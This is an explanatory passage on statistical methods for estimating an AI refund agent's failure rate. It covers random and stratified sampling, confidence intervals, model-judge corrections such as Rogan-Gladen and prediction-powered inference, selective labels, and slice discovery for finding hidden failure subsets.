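The retailer in the invented example has defined failure and catalogued failure modes, but it does not yet know that its agent gets 3% of refunds wrong. It has to estimate that rate from a limited number of checks. Complaints, ratings and escalated cases cannot replace these checks because none of them gives the right rate, though they take no extra work to collect.

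### Why complaints and ratings mislead

Customers have a reason to complain when the agent wrongly refuses them, but not when it gives them too much money. If the agent becomes more generous, complaints may fall while failures rise.

Even for wrong refusals, the retailer cannot estimate the failure rate from complaints unless it knows what share of affected customers complain. Sixty justified complaints a month could come from 300 wrong refusals if one in five leads to a complaint, or from 600 if one in ten does.

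Ratings have the same problem, and few people give them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. The researchers also inferred satisfaction from what developers typed next, and found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%. They note that a developer can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

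Users often give no sign that a system has failed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and the models marked 62,557 as failures. Of these, 79% were invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of a problem, 12% were visible, and 9% were mixed. The researchers then had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were invisible.

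These shares are rough estimates. In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message and so had no chance to complain about the response. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels from a summary of signals that it and two other models had tagged. Two models often agreed on the labels, but they could have made the same mistakes. Still, even at 50%, a company that waited for complaints would miss half of its system's failures.

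Statistical correction only partly removes the bias in user ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated sparse ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model that grouped conversations by topic came within 4 to 13 points, but only when given prior information about how often users send each kind of rating. Without that information, every version of the model missed by 22 to 33 points because, as with the sixty complaints, many failures among users who rarely complain can produce the same ratings as a few failures among users who complain readily. Even the study's smallest error, 4 points, would exceed the refund agent's entire failure rate.

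Escalated cases are biased in a different way, because the agent hands over the requests that are hard for it. Suppose clerks receive 200 such requests and find that the agent's proposed decision was wrong in 40. They can conclude that the agent would have got 20% of the escalated requests wrong, but they still don't know its error rate on the other 9,800. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams that run agents. Those that use model judges send low-confidence outputs to experts and also check a random share of the high-confidence ones. This is sensible, because otherwise nobody would look for mistakes among the high-confidence outputs.

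### A random sample of finished work

A random sample avoids these biases because neither the customer nor the agent influences which cases the experts see. The retailer lists every request from the month, including those that timed out or went to a clerk, and a computer picks 400 with equal probability. The experts then have to check all 400, because the sample is no longer random if they replace a tedious case with an easier one.

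Suppose they find 12 wrong refunds, which gives an estimated failure rate of 12 / 400 = 3.0%. Another sample of 400 refunds would probably contain a slightly different number of failures, so the retailer also needs an interval. The exact 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%, or roughly 160 to 520 wrong refunds a month.

The interval contains the true failure rates that are compatible with 12 failures in a sample of 400. Its lower end is the rate at which a sample of that size would contain 12 or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would contain 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. This is the Clopper-Pearson interval. It is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of an approximation.

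If the retailer drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how likely each rate was before the sample was drawn. The interval also accounts only for chance variation between samples. If the experts misread the policy, or the list leaves out requests that timed out, the true rate can easily lie outside the interval.

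A common shortcut calculates the interval as *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the sample size. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve. For 12 failures in 400 cases, it gives 1.3% to 4.7%, which is too low at both ends. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases. It can be poor even with 400 cases when failures are rare, because its accuracy depends on the number of failures.

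More checks narrow the interval slowly. If the retailer paid for four times as many checks, 1,600 in total, and found 48 failures, the interval would run from about 2.2% to 4.0%, roughly half as wide as before.

### The rule of three

Suppose none of the 12 failures was severe, where "severe" means that the agent paid the wrong customer. The agent may still make this error. If it pays the wrong customer ten times a month, as in the invented catalogue entry, a random sample of 400 refunds has about a 67% chance of containing no such case.

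The shortcut formula is useless here, since it gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A better approach is to find the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no severe errors in *n* cases:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

This is the *rule of three*. For 400 cases, the 95% upper bound is 3 / 400, or about 0.75%. At 10,000 refunds a month, a clean sample of 400 therefore does not rule out 75 severe errors a month. This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The two-sided interval used above splits it between two sides and would extend to about 0.9%.

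The rule also shows how many checks it takes to be confident that severe errors are rare. The experts would need 3,000 checks without finding a severe error to bring the upper bound down to ten a month. Bringing it down to one a month would take 30,000 such checks, equal to three months of the agent's entire work.

### Checking more of the risky cases

The retailer can get more from its 400 checks if it knows something about where costly failures are likely. In *stratified sampling*, it divides the refunds into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose it separates refunds above $300 from the rest and checks 200 of each:

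| Refund | Number a month | Checked | Wrong | Failure rate | Refunds that each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $300 | 1,000 | 200 | 24 | 12% | 5 |
| $300 or less | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 45 |

The experts found 28 failures in 400 checks, but large refunds make up half the sample and only a tenth of all refunds. The retailer therefore has to weight each group's failure rate by its share of all refunds, which gives an overall rate of 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.0%, compared with 7% in the unweighted sample. Counting refunds gives the same result. Each check represents 5 refunds if the refund is large and 45 if it is not, so the failures represent 24 × 5 + 4 × 45 = 300 wrong refunds out of 10,000.

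A simple random sample would have contained only about 40 large refunds, so the retailer now knows much more about them. But the estimate of the overall rate is slightly less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, rises from 0.85 to 0.92 percentage points because the experts checked fewer of the small refunds that make up most of the work.

The gain can be larger for severe errors. If they can happen only on refunds above $300, the retailer can use all 400 checks on those refunds. If it finds none, the upper bound is about 0.75% of those 1,000 refunds, or seven or eight severe errors a month instead of 75. This bound does not hold if severe errors can also happen on smaller refunds.

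*Risk-weighted sampling* goes further and gives each case its own chance of selection, for example a higher one when the agent reports low confidence. The evaluators then divide each failure by the chance that they would have selected it:

estimated failure rate = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*z*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of refunds in the month, *z*ᵢ is 1 if checked refund *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right, and *π*ᵢ is the chance that refund *i* entered the sample. Every refund must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for kinds of refunds that could never be sampled.

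*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested a combination of strata and risk weights on six datasets. It compared methods by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier got about 1% wrong, random sampling's mean squared error with 100 labels was about nine times that of the combined method, so random sampling would need roughly 900 labels to match it. On a credit dataset where 19% of predictions were wrong, random sampling's error was only 1.4 times that of the combined method. On breast cancer data, risk weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combination did better than random sampling. On two datasets, risk weights alone beat the combination.

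The gain depends on how well the score used for weighting predicts failures. Suppose a refund has only a 1 in 500 chance of selection because the agent is very confident about it, but it turns out to be wrong. If it is selected, that one failure represents 500 cases and adds five percentage points to the estimated rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in estimating rare language-model failures. The variance is large when a few failures carry most of the weight, and an affordable sample can miss some failures entirely. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) stabilizes such estimates with the Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by the total number of cases, *N*.

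For the retailer, the safest choice is probably a mixed design, with extra checks on large refunds and a random sample of everything else. This design does not depend on the agent's confidence, which is unreliable where the agent has a blind spot.

### Model judges and the Rogan-Gladen correction

Experts can check hundreds of the 10,000 refunds, while a model judge can score all of them. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who answered a question about evaluation methods for 31 deployed systems. Of these systems, 74% relied on people for evaluation, 52% used model judges, and many used both.

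Suppose the retailer's judge has a sensitivity of 0.80, so it flags 80% of the wrong refunds, and a specificity of 0.97, so it passes 97% of the right ones. With 300 wrong refunds among 10,000, its output looks like this:

| | Wrong refunds | Right refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags** | 240 | 291 | 531 |
| **Judge passes** | 60 | 9,409 | 9,469 |

The judge flags 5.31% of refunds when only 3% are wrong. Out of 10,000 refunds, it misses 60 of the 300 wrong ones, but it also flags 3% of the 9,700 correct ones. That produces 291 false alarms, which make up more than half of its flags.

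Whether a judge overstates or understates the failure rate depends on the true rate, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This judge flags too large a share of refunds when fewer than about 13% are wrong, and too small a share when more are.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. If *θ* is the true failure rate, the flagged share is the sum of true and false alarms:

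flagged share = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the *Rogan-Gladen estimator*:

*θ* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund judge, the estimate is (0.0531 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0231 / 0.77 = 0.03, which matches the true rate of 3.0%.

The denominator, Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags right and wrong refunds equally often. The smaller it is, the more the formula magnifies any error in its inputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore assumes that the judge beats random guessing.

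In practice, the retailer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, a group of refunds that both the experts and the judge have scored. When failures are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly distort the estimated failure rate. If the judge's true specificity were 0.96 but the retailer used 0.97, the judge would flag 6.28% of refunds and the corrected rate would be 4.3%. The formula can also give a negative rate, which is a sign that the calibration is wrong or too noisy to use. If the judge flagged only 2% of refunds, the same calculation would give −1.3%.

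*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to results from 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers. GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each pair were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (a specificity of 0.968). With only 94 dissimilar pairs, the exact 95% interval for specificity runs from about 0.91 to 0.99, and the researchers rightly carried this uncertainty into their final intervals. They also acknowledge that the method requires the model's error rates to be the same across all 65,704 pairs.

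### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine many judge scores with a few expert labels is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any setting with plentiful predictions and scarce measurements. It measures the judge's average error on the expert-checked cases and subtracts it from the judge's result on the rest:

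estimated failure rate = (1 / *N*) Σ *f*(unchecked case) − (1 / *n*) Σ (*f*(checked case) − *y*)

In this formula, *N* is the number of unchecked cases and *n* is the number of checked cases. The judge's score *f* is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, and the expert's label *y* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the judge flags 510 (5.31%) of the 9,600 refunds that the experts did not check. Among the 400 they did check, it flags 21, while the experts find 12 wrong. The judge therefore overstates the error rate on the checked refunds by 9 / 400, or 2.25 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 5.31% − 2.25% = 3.06%.

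The formula requires the checked and unchecked refunds to be random draws from the same population. The judge must also be independent of the labels, so the retailer cannot tune the judge's instructions on the same 400 refunds. If both conditions hold, the interval is valid for large samples however bad the judge is. With the original version of the method, poor predictions can make the interval wider than one based on the expert labels alone, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) describes their effect as a failure to improve efficiency. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the widening by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. The weight can fall to zero, which leaves the ordinary estimate from the expert labels.

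The refund example shows how much the choice matters. The margins below are large-sample approximations for the same 400 expert checks and the same judge:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Expert checks alone | ± 1.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ± 2.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, original | ± 1.9 |
| PPI++ | ± 1.4 |

With two of the three corrections, the retailer would have got a better estimate by ignoring the judge and counting the experts' 12 failures. With PPI++, the 400 checks give an estimate about as precise as 600 would without a judge. That gain is useful but small for 9,600 extra scores. False alarms are almost as common as real failures here, so the judge's scores carry limited information about the failure rate.

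Lee and colleagues found the same thing on real data. They tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, to see whether Rogan-Gladen estimates would be more precise than a direct count using the same labels. None of the seven was good enough to make them more precise, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. A retailer therefore has to test its judge on refunds before it can tell whether the judge saves any work.

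Unlike prediction-powered inference, the Rogan-Gladen method does not need a calibration set with the same failure rate as live work. Suppose half of the refunds in the retailer's calibration set are wrong. On that set the judge understates the failure rate by 8.5 points, because its missed failures far outnumber its false alarms. Prediction-powered inference would add those 8.5 points to the live result and estimate a failure rate of 13.8%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 3.0%, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. But if the wrong refunds in the calibration set came from complaints, they may be unusually obvious, which would inflate the judge's measured sensitivity. With a measured sensitivity of 0.95 instead of the true 0.80, the estimate would fall to 2.5%. The simplest protection for either method is to calibrate on a random sample of live refunds.

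### How judges go wrong

The assumption of constant error rates fails in practice, sometimes badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two model judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, grade answers to maths and biology questions from two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Youden's *J* ranged from 0.09 to 0.67:

| Subject and judge | *J* on Gemma 3's answers | *J* on Qwen 2.5's answers |
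|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large's *J* of 0.09 has an interval that includes zero, so the judge may have been no better than chance at telling Gemma 3's right biology answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler reused one model's calibration to compare both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Neither judge is among the strongest of 2026, and a better one might have a higher *J*. But a retailer that switches its agent to a new model should not assume that the judge's old error rates still apply.

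Judges can also favour outputs for reasons unrelated to correctness. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a language model and human raters scored feedback written by teaching assistants and by a language model. Compared with the human raters, the model judge gave the machine-written feedback higher scores and the teaching assistants' feedback lower scores. The researchers read this as a bias towards text that the judge generates. The human raters could also have been biased, so the comparison does not prove whose scores were right. *RPRA* (2026), citing work from 2024, reports that single judges can prefer certain lengths and styles.

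This matters even if the retailer never compares its agent with a human. Suppose the judge is more likely to miss a wrong refusal when the explanation is long and polite. If an update makes the agent's explanations longer, the judge will miss more wrong refusals, its flagged share will fall, and the agent will seem to have improved. Experts would need to label a new random sample to show that the judge is missing more.

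### Late and disputed labels

All of these methods assume that an expert can tell whether a case was handled correctly, but sometimes nobody can tell yet. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose developers learn of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. The refund agent has a milder version of this problem, because a customer may dispute a decision with their bank weeks later. If half of all failures are discovered within 30 days, the latest month will appear to have a failure rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 3%. The retailer should compare months after the same delay, such as 90 days after each month ends, and use expert checks for anything more recent.

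The experts cannot agree on how to label some other refunds, so the failure rate depends on how the retailer counts them, as it did with the split payments. The retailer should report the range of possible rates instead of dropping those cases. A third expert can settle some of them, but if the policy is ambiguous, the retailer has to rewrite the requirement.

Expert mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If experts mark 1% of correct refunds as wrong, they raise the estimate by almost one percentage point when the true failure rate is 3%. A second expert should recheck every refund the first marks as wrong and a random sample of those marked as right, because rechecking only the supposed failures would lower the estimate.

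### Outcomes that the decision itself removes

Labels are hardest to recover when the system's own decision prevents anyone from seeing them. For example, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians had long studied a closely related problem called verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already look ill, so a study of only tested patients can misjudge how well a diagnostic method works on everyone else. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found cases of selective labels in hiring, child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

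The outcomes that can be observed may leave a system's failure rate very uncertain. Suppose a lender's system approves 600 of 1,000 applications and refuses the other 400. Of the approved applicants, 30 fail to repay, so 5% of the approvals were wrong. The lender cannot observe how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. If refusing someone who would have repaid also counts as a failure, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 3% (30 in 1,000) to 43% (430 in 1,000). More applications would not narrow that range. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) states formally that the average loss is not identified without further assumptions.

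One such assumption is that refused applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded features. The lender can then predict the missing outcomes from the visible ones, a method called reject inference. The prediction fails if loan officers relied on something they did not record, such as an unconvincing interview. It is also weak for kinds of applicant the lender always refused, because there are no similar approved cases to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) suggests filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' decisions in cases where experts consistently agree. That is reasonable when the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, the method will treat their prejudiced decisions as correct outcomes.

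The more direct remedy is to observe some of the missing outcomes. Suppose the lender approves 20 of the 400 refused applicants at random and 15 of them repay. It can then estimate that about 300 of the 400 would have repaid, with an exact 95% interval of roughly 204 to 365. The interval is still wide, but it no longer depends on a guess about how refused applicants behave. The lender loses money on the five loans that aren't repaid. The same approach would be unacceptable where a wrong approval could injure someone.

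For most refunds the retailer has an easier task, because the right answer exists even when nobody has looked it up. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes such hidden labels from those that never exist. A clerk can check a refused request against the delivery record and the policy. Damaged goods are an exception, because if the agent refuses a claim without asking for the item, nobody inspects it and the customer may throw it away. The retailer could promptly ask a random sample of these customers to send their items in at its own expense.

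## Finding the failures that an average hides

The retailer's experts found 12 wrong refunds in their random sample of 400. Suppose that one of them notices how many of the 12 involve orders in a foreign currency, and splits the sample by currency:

| Refunds checked | Number | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Home currency | 380 | 6 | 1.6% |
| All | 400 | 12 | 3.0% |

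Foreign-currency refunds are a *slice*, a definable subset of cases. They make up a twentieth of the sample but half of its failures. They are also a blind spot, because the agent's confidence is just as high for them as for other refunds.

The 30% error rate comes from only 20 cases, and its exact 95% interval runs from about 12% to 54%. If the retailer handles 500 foreign-currency refunds a month, between 60 and 270 of them could be wrong, which is too wide a range to plan around. The experts would have to check about 4,000 randomly sampled refunds to find 200 in a foreign currency, so it is much less work to sample 200 foreign-currency refunds directly. If 60 of those are wrong, the rate is still 30%, but the interval narrows to about 24% to 37%, or roughly 120 to 185 wrong refunds a month.

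This slice was easy to find because the order record includes the currency and an expert thought to look at it.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

In a well-known medical example, nobody had recorded the attribute that mattered. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) by inserting a drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, which had labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, but none for drains.

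A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test images for drains and scored the two groups separately. The AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

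Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets that can affect performance. Their result comes from an early research model, so it does not show how well today's X-ray products work. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) still describes medical imaging systems that do well on average and fail on clinically meaningful subsets. These subsets do not always match the attributes developers have recorded.

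### Slices that experts name in advance

The simplest way to look for blind spots is to ask people who know the work which cases might be difficult. The retailer's senior clerks might list foreign currencies, damaged goods and orders that arrived in several parcels. The evaluators then check enough refunds of each kind to estimate its failure rate.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested this approach on a model that detects hip fractures. Its AUROC was 0.994, and it caught 98.1% of fractures. When a radiologist labelled the fractures by location and appearance, the team found that the model caught only 91.1% of cervical fractures, a less common type, and 90.0% of subtle ones.

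A list like this leaves out whatever the people who wrote it did not think of, and it can go out of date when treatments or products change. It also works only for attributes that someone has recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes this point about features of the image signal that clinical logs do not contain. The retailer has the same problem with blurred photos of damaged goods unless someone labels them.

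Failures in combinations of attributes are also hard to measure. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 20 slices, and combining them in pairs defines another 180, most of which would contain few of the 400 checked refunds.

Evaluators can also read through the errors and look for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. They don't need a list for this, but they do need to recognise the pattern, and a rare slice may contribute only one error to the sample.

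### How Domino finds slices automatically

*Slice discovery* methods search for groups of errors, called slices, without a list of attributes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects birds in photographs. Birds and skies usually appeared together in its training data, so the model reports birds in empty skies. The Domino method looks for such a slice in three steps.

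Domino first *embeds* each photo, which means turning it into a list of numbers so that similar photos have similar numbers. It places images and text in the same space, so a photo of a sky lies near the word "sky".

Domino then groups photos that look alike and on which the model made the same kind of error. It does this by fitting a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. The fit maximises

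Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*j*) × P(*z*ᵢ | *j*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *j*)^γ

where *j* is a cluster, *z*ᵢ is the embedding of photo *i*, *y*ᵢ is its correct label and *ŷ*ᵢ is the model's prediction. The weight γ controls how much the errors matter. If γ is zero, Domino groups photos only by appearance. As γ rises, it increasingly separates false alarms from missed birds and correct answers, but the photos in a cluster may have less in common.

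Finally, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase. It takes the cluster's average embedding, subtracts the average for the most common class in the cluster, and picks from a long list the phrase that best matches the remainder. The subtraction removes what is typical of the whole class, so the phrase describes what sets the cluster apart.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the type of slice. A simple baseline that grouped cases by correct label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering when the model relied on a misleading correlation, as with birds and skies.

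The choice of embedding limits what any such method can find. Evaluators often use the tested model's internal representation, but training tends to remove details that seem irrelevant to the model's task. If the detail that defines a slice is missing, clustering cannot recover that slice. The chest drains were an easier case because the model relied on them. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the model's internal features, 84% of the cases in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. The same method achieved little on X-rays of bones and joints.

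### How well slice discovery works

To measure how many blind spots these methods miss, researchers need a model whose blind spots they already know. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, created such models by training them to detect squares in generated pictures of simple shapes. They deliberately mislabelled certain subsets of the training pictures, such as those with both a square and a circle. The models then got nearly every picture in those subsets wrong and nearly every other picture right.

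The researchers built 100 combinations of dataset and model, each with one to three blind spots, and ran four discovery methods on them. They counted a blind spot as found if a method's clusters covered at least 80% of it, ignoring clusters that lay less than 80% inside it. They then repeated the experiment on real photographs, with blind spots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

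| Method | Share of blind spots found, generated pictures | Share found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half of the blind spots in photographs, despite the easier thresholds. The methods generally found a smaller share when a model had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one cluster. Most also did worse on narrowly defined blind spots, which is a concern for the retailer because "damaged goods bought abroad with a voucher" is harder to find than "foreign currency". Plumb and colleagues developed PlaneSpot themselves. They caution that blind spots created with wrong labels may differ from natural ones.

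A cluster is useful only if someone can work out what it shows. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 computer science students to look at groups of 20 photographs and describe where an object detector was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the detector's errors. The students did not know which method produced which group. They wrote 180 hypotheses, including one that the detector often missed broccoli on pizza.

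The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description and found enough to test 136 hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points below its average for that object. By this standard, 73% of the hypotheses from Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

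A group that was easy to describe was no more likely to lead to a correct hypothesis. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a Domino or PlaneSpot group matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all groups from the two methods. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

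Plumb and colleagues explain how a group of errors that all fit one description can mislead. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method designed to return errors might return only the other 10%, and the model would then seem to fail on all such photographs. In the same way, a retailer that finds ten wrong refunds for gifts cannot tell whether gifts are a problem until it knows how many gift refunds were right.

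### Paying people to find confident errors

Evaluators can also pay people to look for cases the system gets wrong with high confidence. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did this in *Beat the Machine* (2011) with software that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such pages made up less than 0.1% of the web. If the software missed 5% of them, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one miss.

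The researchers asked online workers to submit pages that would fool the software. At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether a page had fooled it. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the software wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Some sent in random pages and insisted that the software was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid up to 50 cents per error, with higher payments when the software was more confident.

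With this design, 27% of the submitted pages were errors, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly over the software's confidence scores. For a second system, which detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The software had been completely confident in about a quarter of the errors the workers found. A new model could learn to classify these errors, which suggests that they shared recognisable patterns.

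Later projects varied the task. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, workers saw a simple rule that approximated the model's confident predictions and tried to challenge it. The CATS4ML contest, described in Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, invited researchers and developers to find images that models confidently misclassified.

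The retailer could pay clerks to write difficult refund requests and submit them to a copy of the agent that cannot move money. A clerk who has dealt with foreign orders for years might find the currency problem in an afternoon. But the retailer would find only the problems that its clerks could imagine. The workers were also trying to find errors, so the 27% is not a failure rate.

### Language models and agent traces

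Most early work on slice discovery dealt with image classification. Since 2025, researchers have adapted it to language models, whose answers are harder to sort into right and wrong. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses steps similar to Domino's. A language model describes what went wrong in each failure, and the method embeds each description with its question and clusters the embeddings. A language model then names each cluster by comparing some of the failures in it with similar questions that the tested model answered correctly.

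*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) arranges all the cases in a test, including those the model got right, in a tree of capabilities and lists the branches where the model does badly. Because correct answers are included, each branch has its own failure rate, which can't be calculated from clusters of failures alone. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm selects errors that may belong to the same group, or slice, and a human annotator confirms or rejects them. On several slices of a toxic-comment dataset, this gave competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available slice labels.

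Evaluators can also use an agent's traces to see how a failure happened. Suppose the refund agent should convert a foreign price at the exchange rate on the day of purchase. The traces might show that it used the current rate in most of the wrong refunds and never looked up a rate in others.

*Insights Generator* (2026) uses language models to read samples of 50 to 200 traces, suggest patterns and then count them. It also looks for silent failures and missing steps. A missing step leaves no text to search for, so the model is instructed to imagine what the trace would contain if the agent had taken the step, search for that, and compare the traces with and without it. The retailer could search for exchange-rate lookups and then compare the failure rates of foreign-currency refunds with and without one.

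Having a model read every trace can be too expensive for very large systems. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system for analysing millions of steps. It embeds each step of each trace, clusters the steps, and uses a language model only to name the clusters from a small sample. Engineers can then search the full text and count how often each kind of step occurs. The retailer, with 10,000 refunds a month, may not need the cheaper system.

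Dar, whose company built Taxi, warns that the clusters can miss nuances and that old categories can misrepresent new behaviour. A cluster of steps shows only what the agent did, so the retailer still needs expert labels to learn whether those refunds were wrong. A common step may be harmless, like the repeated steps in the earlier study of investigation agents.

Model-written descriptions need checking too. *ProbeAgent* (2026) accepts a description of a group of failures only if it fits every failure in the group and none of the most similar failures outside it. This makes the description precise, but the test uses only failures, so it does not show how often the agent fails when the description applies. The retailer can find that out by having experts check new refunds that match the description, including correct ones.

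### Why a search produces false alarms

The more slices the evaluators examine, the more likely they are to find one that looks bad by chance. A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for about one harmless slice in 20. If the retailer tests 100 harmless slices, it should expect about five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%.

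These accidental findings can look serious. Suppose the agent fails on 3% of refunds in every slice, and the experts check 20 refunds from each of 100 slices. About two of the slices will have at least three wrong refunds among the 20 checked, an apparent failure rate of 15% or more. An evaluator who reports only the worst slices will present them as blind spots. *meval* (2025) therefore warns against choosing which subgroups to test after looking at the results.

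One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 100 slices each test must meet a level of 0.05%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses this correction and compares each subgroup with all the remaining cases. The foreign-currency slice would easily meet the 0.05% level, because if currency made no difference, the chance that six or more of the 12 failures would fall among those 20 refunds is less than 1 in 100,000. The first sample was therefore strong evidence that foreign-currency refunds fail more often, although it gave little information about how much more often.

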